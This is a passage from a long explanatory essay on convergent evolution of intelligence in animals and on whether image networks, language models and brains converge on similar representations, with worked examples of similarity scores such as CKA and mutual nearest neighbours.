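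Biologists still disagree about what the evolution of citrate use in one *E. coli* population shows. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, argue that the population also had to keep its potential to use citrate until competition subsided. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, question the emphasis on contingency, though they confirm that no other population has evolved citrate use in the 20 years since. In earlier work, their group selected directly for citrate users and obtained them much faster. The long wait therefore depended partly on the experiment's feeding routine, and the result of one success in twelve populations applies to that routine rather than to *E. coli* in general.

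The anole lizards of the Caribbean are a natural experiment in convergent evolution. On each of the large islands, some species live on tree trunks near the ground and have long legs, while others live on twigs and have short ones. Species on one island are mostly more closely related to one another than to their lookalikes elsewhere, so these body types evolved several times. But all anoles inherited the same body plan and the same ways of growing a leg, so only the proportions had to change on each island.

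*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews many such studies. It finds that repeated outcomes are common in laboratory replays if we define outcomes broadly, for example by which genes change instead of which exact mutations occur. But lineages that have diverged more are less likely to respond in the same way. Predictions are therefore safest for close relatives, which tell us least about minds with a different origin.

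### Crows, parrots and apes

Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago. Güntürkün and Bugnyar infer that the advanced problem-solving of crows, parrots and apes evolved separately, because nobody has reported comparable problem-solving in living reptiles. The inference is reasonable, although researchers have tested reptiles less than birds and mammals.

One test is whether an animal can find an object that was moved while hidden. An experimenter might put food under a cup, slide the cup behind a screen, leave the food there and bring back the empty cup. Many birds and mammals can find an object after watching it disappear, but only corvids (the crow family), parrots and apes tend to pass this harder test. Corvids also do well in social tasks. For example, ravens that have hidden food distinguish between rivals that saw them hide it and rivals that didn't.

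In another test, an animal holds a piece of food and can exchange it later for better food or for more of it. Güntürkün and Bugnyar compare the longest waits that various researchers have recorded:

| Animal | Wait for better food | Wait for more food |
|---|---|---|
| Crows and ravens | 3–6 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Goffin cockatoos | 1.5 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Capuchin monkeys | 40 seconds | Usually 20 seconds |
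| Macaques and chimpanzees | No figure | 3–4 minutes |

Crows can wait as long as chimpanzees for a reward, but they rarely do when the reward is only more of the same food. Large-billed crows could judge how well they had done on a memory test but not how well they were about to do, whereas rhesus monkeys could do both.

The convergence here is in behaviour, and we can't assume that similar behaviour has similar causes. Güntürkün and Bugnyar note that cooperation may draw on learning, self-control, memory and an understanding of others, in different proportions in different species. Some of these components may be older than the split between birds and mammals. Newly hatched chicks have a sense of number, and pigeons and rodents can remember what happened where and when. Crows and apes may therefore have evolved similar abilities independently, but from components partly inherited from a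 common ancestor.

### How birds and mammals build their circuits

Anatomists long assumed that birds couldn't think much because birds have no neocortex, the six-layered sheet that covers most of a mammal's forebrain. Birds have clusters of neurons there instead. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes how two anatomists disagreed about the origin of these clusters. From the 1960s onwards, Harvey Karten traced connections in adult brains and found circuits in birds that resembled those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the neocortex and the main bird structure, the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), grow from different areas of the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. He concluded that the two structures had evolved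 separately.

Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 brought the two approaches together. In one, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues examined a circuit that processes sensory information in chicks, mice and geckos. In each animal, input neurons receive signals from the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain, and pass them to integrating neurons. The integrating neurons pass them to output neurons, which send the results to other parts of the brain.

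The team injected chick embryos at different ages with a chemical that marks newly formed cells. The input neurons form first in the chick's DVR, but in the mouse neocortex they form after other kinds of neuron, and the last neurons to form become integrating neurons. At the same level of a chick's brain, the last neurons don't join the circuit at all. The chick's DVR also grows from an area that in mammals mostly produces parts of the amygdala and the cortex for smell. Geckos have one circuit that develops in the mammalian order and another that develops in the same order as the chick's DVR.

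Some cell types differed too. Neurons that excite other neurons had very different patterns of gene activity in chick and mouse, while neurons that inhibit others had very similar ones. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba et al., 2025) likewise found that birds share most of their inhibitory types with mammals and reptiles, while excitatory types have mostly diverged, except in the region of the hippocampus. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker et al., 2025) used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that control which genes are active in a cell. It also found that inhibitory cells were very similar and that excitatory cells were similar to varying degrees. The closest match was between one part of the bird pallium, the mesopallium, and the deep layers of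 the mammalian cortex.

The arrangement of the circuit seems to have converged, but the excitatory cells and the order in which the circuit is built differ, and the inhibitory cells were inherited from a common ancestor. The arrangement isn't identical, either. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* (2021) notes that the integrating neurons in birds send more feedback to the other neurons, and that the input neurons in the DVR connect directly to the striatum, a region involved in choosing movements.

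Rueda-Alaña and colleagues' conclusion that the circuits are convergent depends partly on the assumption that homologous circuits must develop in equivalent ways. The cerebellum gives this assumption some support, since birds and mammals inherited it from a common ancestor and it forms in the same sequence in both. But Zaremba and colleagues found that neurons from different parts of a bird embryo can mature into very similar types. If development is that flexible, two lineages might inherit the same circuit but later develop it differently. Experts still disagree about whether Puelles or Karten was right. Maria Tosches, who studies the development of vertebrate brains, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was, while Güntürkün thought the findings fitted Karten's ideas better.

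### Octopuses

Octopuses are much more distant relatives. Mills and colleagues say our last common ancestor with them was presumably a tiny marine worm with little intelligence. An octopus's brain has nothing like a pallium, and most of its neurons are in its arms. Yet octopuses escape from aquarium tanks, solve puzzles, unscrew jars and carry shells to use as shields.

The convergence in octopuses is again in behaviour, but without similar circuits. The shared inheritance is smaller than for corvids, though it still includes neurons. The evidence about what octopuses understand is weaker, because an animal might learn to unscrew a jar by trial and error. If controlled tests showed that octopuses reason about hidden objects as crows do, that would be better evidence of convergence than finding the same ability in another bird species.

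### How much repeated origins can show

To put numbers on this, suppose that ten lineages faced demands that might favour some ability, and four of them evolved it. On the "easy" hypothesis, each lineage had a 50 per cent chance of evolving the ability, and on the "hard" hypothesis it had a 1 per cent chance. If the lineages are independent and each has a chance p, the probability of k origins in n lineages is proportional to

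p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

With k = 4 and n = 10, the result is about 100,000 times as probable under the easy hypothesis as under the hard one. Someone who initially thought the hard hypothesis was 1,000 times more likely should now favour the easy one by about 100 to 1.

But suppose that the ten lineages form two groups of five, and all four origins are in the same group. The ancestor of that group had evolved machinery that makes the ability easy to acquire, and the other group never got it. We then have only two trials of how easily the ability evolves from scratch, one of which succeeded, and the evidence favours the easy hypothesis by only about 25 to 1. We still have good evidence for the narrower claim that lineages with the machinery usually evolve the ability, because four out of five did.

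Most real cases are in between. Statisticians who survey people from the same households use a formula that works here too:

effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The correlation ρ is 0 if one lineage's outcome gives no information about another's, and 1 if they always agree. With a correlation of 0.5, ten lineages are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand are equivalent to slightly less than two. Nobody has measured ρ for eyes or intelligence, so we can't count the 40 times eyes evolved as 40 independent trials.

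We also rarely know n, because biologists notice lineages that evolved something remarkable but can easily overlook those that had the chance and didn't. An outcome may also recur because mutation produces it often, as with the RNA shapes described earlier, rather than because it works best.

The count of origins, k, can also be too low. Mills and colleagues cite the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij, who found that supposedly unique innovations tend to be very ancient, so signs of other origins may have disappeared. For example, an ancestor of today's plants and algae captured a photosynthetic bacterium, and biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they recognised that an amoeba had done much the same about 100 million years ago. We know of only three such amoeba species, and if they had died out long ago, we might never have known about them. Vermeij also argued that the first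 lineage to evolve something can occupy the available niche and keep others out. A single known origin is therefore weak evidence that something is hard to evolve.

### Observer selection and hard steps

Our own lineage's success doesn't show how hard intelligence is to evolve, because anyone who asks the question must belong to a lineage that became intelligent. If the successful group in the two-group example includes us, its success was guaranteed under either hypothesis, and we should leave it out. The remaining group failed, which is weak evidence *against* the easy hypothesis, by about two to one.

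The physicist Brandon Carter used this sort of reasoning in 1983 to argue that intelligence is rare. As Mills and colleagues explain, his argument starts from the fact that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than that, we should have expected to appear much earlier. It would be a coincidence if it typically took about that long, because biology and the life of a star have no direct connection. Carter concluded that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, and that we are one of the rare exceptions.

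In his model, the path to intelligence includes n hard steps, each with an average waiting time that is long compared with the time available. The probability of completing all of them by time t is roughly proportional to t^n. On planets where they all happen before time runs out, the last one happens on average n/(n + 1) of the way through, which is halfway for one step, two thirds for two, and four fifths for four. More recent estimates suggest that the Earth will stay habitable for only another 1 to 2 billion years. That puts us 70 to 80 per cent of the way through, which would fit three or four hard steps.

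The fraction n/(n + 1) doesn't depend on how hard the steps are. The few planets where observers arise have much the same history whether each step takes, on average, a hundred or a million times the available time. So the fact that intelligence evolved here doesn't show how hard it was to evolve, and the timing adds little evidence.

In a 2012 paper on whether evolution shows that human-level AI is feasible, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found that the answer depends on a disputed rule for reasoning from one's own existence. If we should treat our existence as evidence that the universe has many observers, it supports the view that intelligence evolves easily. If we should reason only as typical members of whatever observers there are, our existence is not evidence for or against that view, provided the universe is large enough to contain observers even if intelligence rarely evolves.

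Convergent evolution partly solves this problem. Humans could have existed without clever crows or octopuses, so our existence didn't guarantee that we would find intelligence in them. But their intelligence is evidence only about evolution after their lineages split from ours. Crows are evidence about what can happen to a land vertebrate in 320 million years, and octopuses about a longer period that began with a small animal with neurons. All animals share whatever luck went into the origin of life and of complex cells, so comparing them can't show how likely those events were.

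The evidence from crows also can't show how hard it was to get from intelligence like theirs to a technological civilisation, since we know of only one case. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have arisen in several related species, and that ours then drove the others to extinction. They also note that nearly all the traits that seem necessary for technology, such as using tools and passing on learned behaviour, exist in other animals. That makes the step to technology look easier, though the combination of traits can be rare even if each one is widespread.

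Mills and colleagues mainly propose that there may be no hard steps at all. Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for complex cells, animals and humans, and geological change made it suitable for each in turn. On this account, humans appeared late because conditions became right for them only late. Mills and colleagues claim to offer a testable alternative to Carter's argument, not to have refuted it. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends the hard steps partly because they simply explain why we see no sign of other civilisations. Mills and colleagues reply that we have searched too little for the absence of signs to be puzzling.

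### From animals to machines

Kulveit and Hadshar want to use convergence in animals to predict what advanced AI will be like, while accepting that biology is very different from AI. One of their examples is higher intelligence, which evolved in apes, corvids, elephants and the whale family, all of which are social. A possible explanation is that modelling a fixed environment better soon brings diminishing returns, but the returns may continue if the environment consists of other minds that are also improving. If this explanation is right, machines that compete with other clever machines might face the same pressure to become more intelligent.

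Convergent evolution in animals is evidence about machines only if the machines' abilities arose independently, in response to similar problems and under similar constraints. A skill that a language model learned from human writing did not arise independently. Agreement between two models trained on much the same text is more like a trait that two birds inherited from a common ancestor, such as feathers, than like convergence.

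Convergence also requires similar problems, and predicting text is not much like competing with rivals for food. A machine that learned by trial and error among many competitors, without any human data, would face a problem closer to a crow's.

Even when animals and machines face the same problem, we can't always infer how machines will behave from how animals do, because their constraints may differ. Kulveit and Hadshar observe that most animals don't pursue goals very consistently, and that we also need to know their instincts and habits to predict their behaviour. They guess that greater consistency would take more information processing than it is worth to an animal. A machine with cheap electricity and plenty of computing power might not face that limit, so animals' inconsistency is a poor reason to expect machines to be inconsistent.

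These conditions apply when we predict machines from animals. Once we have observed a similarity between the two, differences in their constraints make it *more* informative, provided the similarity arose independently in each. If a brain that runs on food and a network that runs on electricity arrive at the same solution, the limits peculiar to either one can't explain it.

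## Whether artificial networks learn the same representations

Researchers can retrain a network many times and control what the runs have in common, which they can't do with evolution. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image networks with the same design and the same photographs but different random starting weights. Each classified between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent of new images correctly. The team paired each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activity correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations close to 1 and the worst about 0.3, so some features develop reliably and others are specific to one network. Groups of units sometimes corresponded where single units didn't. For example, six units in one network might cover the same variety of faces as five in another. In 2020, Chris Olah and his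 collaborators made the speculative claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. They called this universality.

### The Platonic hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different objectives and different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the events behind them to the things outside the cave.

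Huh and colleagues sorted 78 image networks by how many of 19 classification tasks each could do well, and found that the competent networks represented photographs more similarly to one another than the weak ones did. They also gave 1,024 photographs from Wikipedia to image networks, and the captions to language models trained only on text. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations of the captions resembled an image network's representations of the photographs.

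They suggest three pressures that could cause this. The first is the number of tasks, because each task rules out some representations, so fewer are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten. The second is capacity. If there is a single best representation, two large networks are both likely to be able to reach it, while two small ones may reach different approximations. The third is the bias towards simplicity that Valle Pérez and colleagues measured in random networks. A large network could fit its data in many ways, but if training favours simple fits, and does so more strongly in larger networks, then large networks should end up with the same few.

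The argument from tasks concerns how many representations remain, but those that remain needn't be more alike. Ten out of a thousand candidates could remain and still differ greatly from one another. The argument from capacity assumes that there is only one best representation. The case for convergence therefore depends heavily on simplicity, or on some other reason why the remaining representations should be alike.

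### What a learner could recover

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about contrastive learners in an idealised world made up of a sequence of separate events. A contrastive learner is a network that learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from random pairs. It turns each observation a into a list of numbers, f(a). To judge a pair, a and b, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results to get the dot product f(a)·f(b).

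The ideal score for a pair is the logarithm of the odds that the pair is genuine. By Bayes' rule, this is

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + a constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a genuine pair consists of a and b, and P(a)P(b) is the probability that a random pair does. The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. Suppose that a and b each make up 10 per cent of all observations, so that 1 per cent of random pairs consist of a followed by b. If 4 per cent of genuine pairs do, their PMI is log 4. If only 1 per cent do, their PMI is zero, and seeing one tells us nothing about whether the other is nearby.

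With enough data, and if the world's statistics are smooth enough, training leads to

f(a)·f(b) = PMI(a, b) + a constant

for every pair. The table of dot products for all pairs is the learner's kernel. Now suppose that every event has exactly one photograph and exactly one sentence, and that no two events share either. Two photographs then occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences do, because both are just labels for the same two events. The PMI is the same for images and text, so the two learners arrive at the same kernel, apart from the constant.

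A kernel determines the lists of numbers only up to a rotation or reflection, so two learners could have identical kernels even if no single unit in one matched a unit in the other. This may be why Li's team found groups of units that corresponded better than individual units did.

Real observations are not one-to-one. No sentence captures everything about watching a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to photograph the thought "I believe in the freedom of speech". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the PMI is the same for every kind of data because of the one-to-one assumption. If the caption "a car" fits both a red car and a blue one, a text learner has one entry in its table where an image learner has two. Huh and colleagues accept this, and suggest that agreement will rise only as far as the information shared by images and text allows. In a preliminary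 test, more detailed captions brought language models' representations closer to those of image networks.

Even in the idealised world, the argument also assumes that both learners sample the same part of reality in similar proportions. If one camera records city streets and another records the seabed, different things occur together, and the two learners should end up with different kernels. A mind that grew up elsewhere could therefore learn its surroundings equally well and have a different kernel.

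The prediction held in one case with real data. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in small photographs, and compared this arrangement with the one inside language models. Both roughly matched the way people perceive colours, with similar colours close together.

### Two similarity scores, worked by hand

To compute the mutual nearest-neighbour score, we find each item's k nearest neighbours in each representation, calculate the fraction of neighbours that appear in both lists, and average that fraction over all items. Suppose an image network places a dog at 0 on a line, a wolf at 1, a cat at 3, a car at 10 and a lorry at 12. A language model places the cat at 0, the dog at 1, the wolf at 4, the car at 10 and the lorry at 12.

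| Item | Nearest in the image network | Nearest in the language model | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Wolf | Cat | 0 | 1 |
| Wolf | Dog | Dog | 1 | 1 |
| Cat | Wolf | Dog | 0 | 1 |
| Car | Lorry | Lorry | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lorry | Car | Car | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Among n items, unrelated representations score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.25 here at k = 1 and 0.5 at k = 2. At k = 4 every other item counts as a neighbour, so any two representations score 1. Both systems separate animals from vehicles, but they differ on whether a dog is more like a wolf or a cat, which affects the score at k = 1 but not at k = 2.

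Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the pairs at once. We subtract the average from each representation and make a table of dot products for every pair of items, K for one network and L for the other. Then

CKA = ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(ΣKᵢⱼ² × ΣLᵢⱼ²).

It is 1 when one table is a scaled copy of the other. For items on a line, it equals the squared correlation between the two sets of positions, about 0.85 in this example. Most of that comes from the wide gap between the animals and the vehicles.

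The highest score that Huh and colleagues found between images and text was 0.16, with k = 10 and 1,024 items. On average, fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same for images and text, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. They left open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain. They chose this score after CKA had shown only a very weak trend. Their reason is sensible, since CKA counts distances between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, which may not matter. But because they had already seen the CKA result, the trend in the new score needed an independent check.

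### Scores that rise by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can score higher on similarity even when their representations are unrelated. One cause is width, the number of units in a layer. If two representations of n items in d units are filled with independent random numbers, their CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.5 at a width of 1,024 units and 0.89 at 8,192. The nearest-neighbour score hardly has this problem, because its chance level depends on n and on k, the number of neighbours compared, but not on width.

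The other cause is depth. Researchers seldom know which layer of one network to compare with which layer of another, so they try every pair and report the highest score. Two networks with 10 layers each give 100 pairs, and two with 30 layers give 900. The highest of 900 chance scores will usually be above the highest of 100.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each photograph has a random one, compare all the layers again, and record the highest score. They repeat this many times and find the threshold τ that about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. If the original score s is above τ, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise it is zero. For example, if s is 0.6 and τ is 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.2.

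Gröger and colleagues applied this method to the same 1,024 photographs and captions, using 204 pairs of an image network and a language model. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They also found that the networks increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart they were. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods rather than on a whole map of reality.

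### How fine the agreement is

A photograph's nearest neighbour among 1,024 may not be very similar to it. If only one other photograph shows a car, it may be the nearest neighbour in both an image network and a language model because nothing else is closer. In a pool of millions, the image network's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by looking for the neighbours of the original 1,024 items in larger and larger pools.

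At k = 10, the score between images and text fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. At k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The scores at 15 million are still far above chance, but they mean that fewer than one in a hundred close neighbours are the same. The larger pool alone doesn't explain the drop, because pairs of language models and pairs of image networks still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large pools. When k was set to a hundredth of the pool, the agreement between images and text stayed about the same at every size. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image networks and language models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

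They then asked whether captions leave out too much detail. They used photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 categories, with machine-written descriptions of up to 500 words. Longer descriptions increased the agreement between images and text, but only up to 100 to 250 words. With CKA, this agreement reached 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between two image networks. With a stricter score, which compares the rank order of all the distances, it reached only 51 to 58 per cent. So missing detail explains only part of the gap, unless even the longest descriptions leave out what the image networks use to tell similar photographs apart.

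Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend continued in newer language models. Models stronger than those in the 2024 study on tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic did not come any closer to image networks. When strength was measured by tests more like the original measures of text prediction, the trend partly continued. They compared the language models with one family of image networks, which could have limited the agreement, so we can't rule out that further progress in both kinds of network would raise it.

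### Neighbours and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger's comparison changed two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so either change could explain the difference between the two results.

To separate these, they needed a global score that ignores distances. They linked all the items in each representation into a minimum spanning tree, the network that connects every item with the smallest total link length, and calculated the share of links the two trees had in common. In the five-item example, the image network's tree links dog to wolf, wolf to cat, cat to car and car to lorry. The language model's tree links cat to dog, dog to wolf, wolf to car and car to lorry. Two of the four links are the same, so the score is 0.5.

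After calibration, this score also rose with the networks' capability. You and colleagues then gave shared links less weight when their lengths differed between the two networks. At a setting where a 10 per cent difference in length cuts a link's weight to about 39 per cent, the local score fell to 39 per cent of its original value and the global score to 35 per cent. At a setting ten times as strict, both fell below 6 per cent and rose much less steeply with capability. They conclude that networks converge on which things are related, at every scale, and much less on how far apart those things are.

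The evidence that distances matter is convincing, because both scores fell so similarly. The evidence for global convergence is weaker. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links, so it is not surprising that the global and local scores had a correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs of networks. A score based only on the links between distant groups would be a better test.

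Koepke and colleagues disagree with Gröger and colleagues about what "local" means. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is about 1 per cent, the proportion at which Koepke's scores stayed stable. Koepke and colleagues therefore interpret the local agreement that survived calibration as the same coarse overlap that a global score measures, such as animals being near other animals. Both sets of results can be correct. Gröger and colleagues showed that agreement on neighbourhoods of this size is not an effect of width or depth, and Koepke and colleagues showed that it doesn't extend to much smaller neighbourhoods. The spanning trees don't help us decide between the two readings, because You and colleagues used the same 1,024 items.

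Image networks and language models have similar representations at the level of broad categories, but the evidence for a closer resemblance is poor. This similarity may not mean that they share concepts, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that part of the apparent agreement may reflect spurious correlations.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models with one another on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. As a control, they compared untrained versions of the models, with random weights. The average CKA was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. Usama and Chang infer that training drives the models apart from a similar starting point, and that much of their similarity comes from the transformer architecture they all share.

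These raw CKA scores came from only 800 problems, so width could account for much of them. By the formula above, random numbers for 800 items and 3,200 units would have a CKA of about 0.8. But the untrained models also scored higher on shared neighbours, at 0.592 against 0.435 with k = 5. Chance would give about 0.006. Untrained networks may place problems close together because they share words or have similar lengths. As *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes, a representation depends on the test inputs as well as on the network, so the networks and their capacity are unlikely to explain all of the similarity.

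The result shows that a high score is poor evidence of convergence without an untrained control. It doesn't show that trained models are less alike in ways that matter. Training might replace a strong resemblance based on wording with a weaker one based on meaning, which would lower the total score even though the models had converged on something more useful.

Usama and Chang also compared different stages of processing. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activity whether it would answer correctly, and split the layers at the point where the classifier first did better than chance. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models were also more alike on problems that few of them could solve (0.897) than on problems that most could (0.830). In mathematics, however, they were more alike on easy problems (0.89) than on hard ones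 (0.76). Usama and Chang suggest that only a few methods work for arithmetic, so models that succeed have to use similar ones, whereas common-sense questions can be answered in many ways. They thought of this explanation after seeing the results, but it could be tested on formal logic, where only a few methods work too.

### Swapping parts and translating

A more practical test is whether one network can use another's representations. In stitching, researchers train a simple map to connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, then check whether the hybrid still works. As Huh and colleagues recount, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi did this in 2015 with two networks, one trained on photographs of objects and the other on photographs of places. The hybrid performed well, and early layers were easier to exchange than later ones. In 2022 Jack Merullo and others connected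 an image network to a language model with a single linear map, and the combination could caption pictures and answer questions about them.

The map in these experiments learns from paired examples, so some of the similarity between the two networks could come from the map's training. In 2025, Rishi Jha and others translated one network's embeddings, which are its representations of texts or images, into another's without paired examples. Their method uses cycle consistency, which means that translating an embedding into the other space and back should return it to where it started. A translator could meet this condition and still be wrong, for example by swapping all the dogs with all the lorries and then swapping them back. The translated embeddings therefore also have to fit the overall shape of the other network's embeddings. This picks out the right translation only if the two shapes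 are similar and not too symmetrical.

Translation without pairs is therefore good evidence that the two spaces have a similar structure, and it doesn't depend on choosing between CKA and nearest neighbours. But Koepke and colleagues object that much of this work uses restricted settings. For example, one experiment that matched images to words without pairs used collections with only 100 categories. With so few categories, broad agreement between the two spaces may be enough to find the right match.

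There is also evidence that networks can do the same thing with different internal representations. Koepke and colleagues cite 2025 work by Akarsh Kumar and others that found such networks. Usama and Chang cite a proof by Lukas Braun, Erin Grant and Andrew Saxe that similarity in function and similarity in representation can be completely independent in networks without non-linear units.

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still differ in which items have the most similar hidden activities. Suppose one network has two hidden units with activities h₁ and h₂, and its output is h₁ + h₂. A second network multiplies the first activity by 100 and divides it by 100 again just before the output, so its outputs are the same. Suppose also that items A, B and C have hidden activities (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2) in the first network. A's nearest neighbour is then B, at a distance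 of 1. In the second network, B is at a distance of 100 from A, so A's nearest neighbour is C, at a distance of 2.

So performance alone doesn't guarantee that two networks have the same neighbours. Something else has to rule out the stretched version, such as a penalty on large weights, which many developers use, or the way training proceeds from small starting weights. These are features of how people train networks, and another process that produced equally capable minds might not have them.

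### Shared data, shared tasks and shared design

Any similarity between two networks could have a common cause. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) varied the possible causes separately in small image networks and small language models.

To isolate the effect of the data, they gave two networks the same architecture, the same task and training sets of the same size, and varied the share of training examples the networks had in common from none to all. CKA generally rose with the overlap, both on new examples of the same sort and on data unlike anything in training. To isolate the effect of the task, they made 800,000 pictures that each combined a coloured shape with a digit. Both networks trained on the same pictures, and only the labels varied. In one version, one network learned to name the shape and the other the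 digit. In another, both learned to name the shape, the digit and the colour. CKA again rose as the tasks became more alike.

| What differed between the networks | What stayed the same | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights only | Architecture, data and task | Some units matched closely and others hardly at all |
| Share of training examples in common | Architecture, task and amount of data | CKA mostly rose with the overlap |
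| Labels | Architecture and images | CKA rose as the labels became more alike |

The networks in each pair had the same width and depth, so the chance effects that Gröger's team found are unlikely to explain these trends. But the experiment on labels didn't perfectly isolate the effect of sharing a task. The networks with identical tasks had to tell apart 800 combinations, while those with different tasks had to learn only 8 shapes or 10 digits. The greater similarity between networks with identical tasks could come partly from the task being harder, which would fit the first of Huh's three pressures. Training both networks to tell apart only the shapes would help separate the two explanations.

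Li and colleagues used one architecture within each comparison and left its effect to future work. The untrained models are indirect evidence that architecture matters, because they had no training in common, though they received the same test problems. The 78 image networks in the Platonic study included 17 transformers and 61 networks of an older design, but they also differed in training data and objectives, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of architecture. Measuring that effect would require changing only the design while keeping the data, the task and the level of performance the same.

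All three common causes are present in today's large language models. Li and colleagues note that GPT, Llama and PaLM all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a huge copy of the public web, as well as on Wikipedia and books. These models also share a basic design and were first trained on the same task, predicting text. A hundred such models might amount to only a few independent trials, by the formula for correlated lineages in the discussion of evolution.

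Comparing images with text removes some of these links but not all. People photograph many of the same things they write about, and an image network trained on labelled photographs learns categories that people chose. In the Platonic study, the image networks that agreed best with language models were CLIP models, which learned from photographs and their captions. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that developers often aim for systems that reason as people do, and that designs suited to available computer chips have an advantage. Training an image network on footage from cameras that nobody had aimed would remove one more common cause, but any language model in the comparison would still have learned from human writing.

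## Whether brains and artificial networks converge

A brain and an artificial network have no common ancestor, are made of different materials, and, as far as anyone knows, learn by different rules. If they still develop similar representations, that is better evidence of convergence than agreement between two language models.

Brains and artificial networks aren't completely independent, though, because people choose the networks' data and usually set them tasks that people can already do. Engineers have also borrowed from biology. Convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters and pass the results through a series of layers, owe part of their design to research on the visual cortex. A feature that engineers copied from the brain did not arise independently, even though brains and networks are made of different materials.

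### Two ways to compare a network with a brain

Researchers present the same pictures or sentences to a network and to a person or animal. They record the brain's responses with electrodes, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), or magnetoencephalography (MEG). fMRI tracks blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels. MEG has coarser spatial detail than fMRI but much finer timing.

The commoner method fits a linear map from the network to the brain. Let X be a table of the network's activity, with a row for each picture and a column for each unit, and let Y be the matching table for neurons or voxels. The researchers look for the table of weights W that minimises

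‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, because a map could usually fit any recordings perfectly when there are more units than pictures. The researchers then use W to predict the brain's responses to pictures left out of the fitting. The correlation between predicted and actual responses is the encoding score.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a brain and a network without any fitting. For each pair of pictures, it measures how much the brain's responses to the two differ and how much the network's do, then correlates the two lists of differences. With a thousand pictures, each list has 499,500 entries.

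The two methods can disagree. Suppose a network has one unit for whether a picture shows an animal and another for whether it is bright. A dog in the dark is (1, 0), a wolf in sunlight is (1, 1) and a lorry in the dark is (0, 0), so the dog is at a distance of 1 from both the wolf and the lorry. Adding three more copies of the brightness unit doubles the distance from dog to wolf but doesn't change the distance from dog to lorry. A linear map can compensate by sharing its weight among the copies, but the RSA score changes. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, point out that electrodes can have the same effect if they happen to pick up many neurons of one kind. In one collection of networks that they cite, the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.73.

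A high encoding score shows that simple weighted sums of the network's unit activity can predict the brain's responses. Both systems transform pictures in very non-linear ways, so this is unlikely to happen by chance. But the sums give little weight to units that don't help, so a network could score well even if most of its units resembled nothing in the brain. The score also depends on the choice of pictures. If every animal in the test pictures stood on grass, a unit that responded to grass would predict a neuron that responded to animals.

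### Object recognition and the contravariance principle

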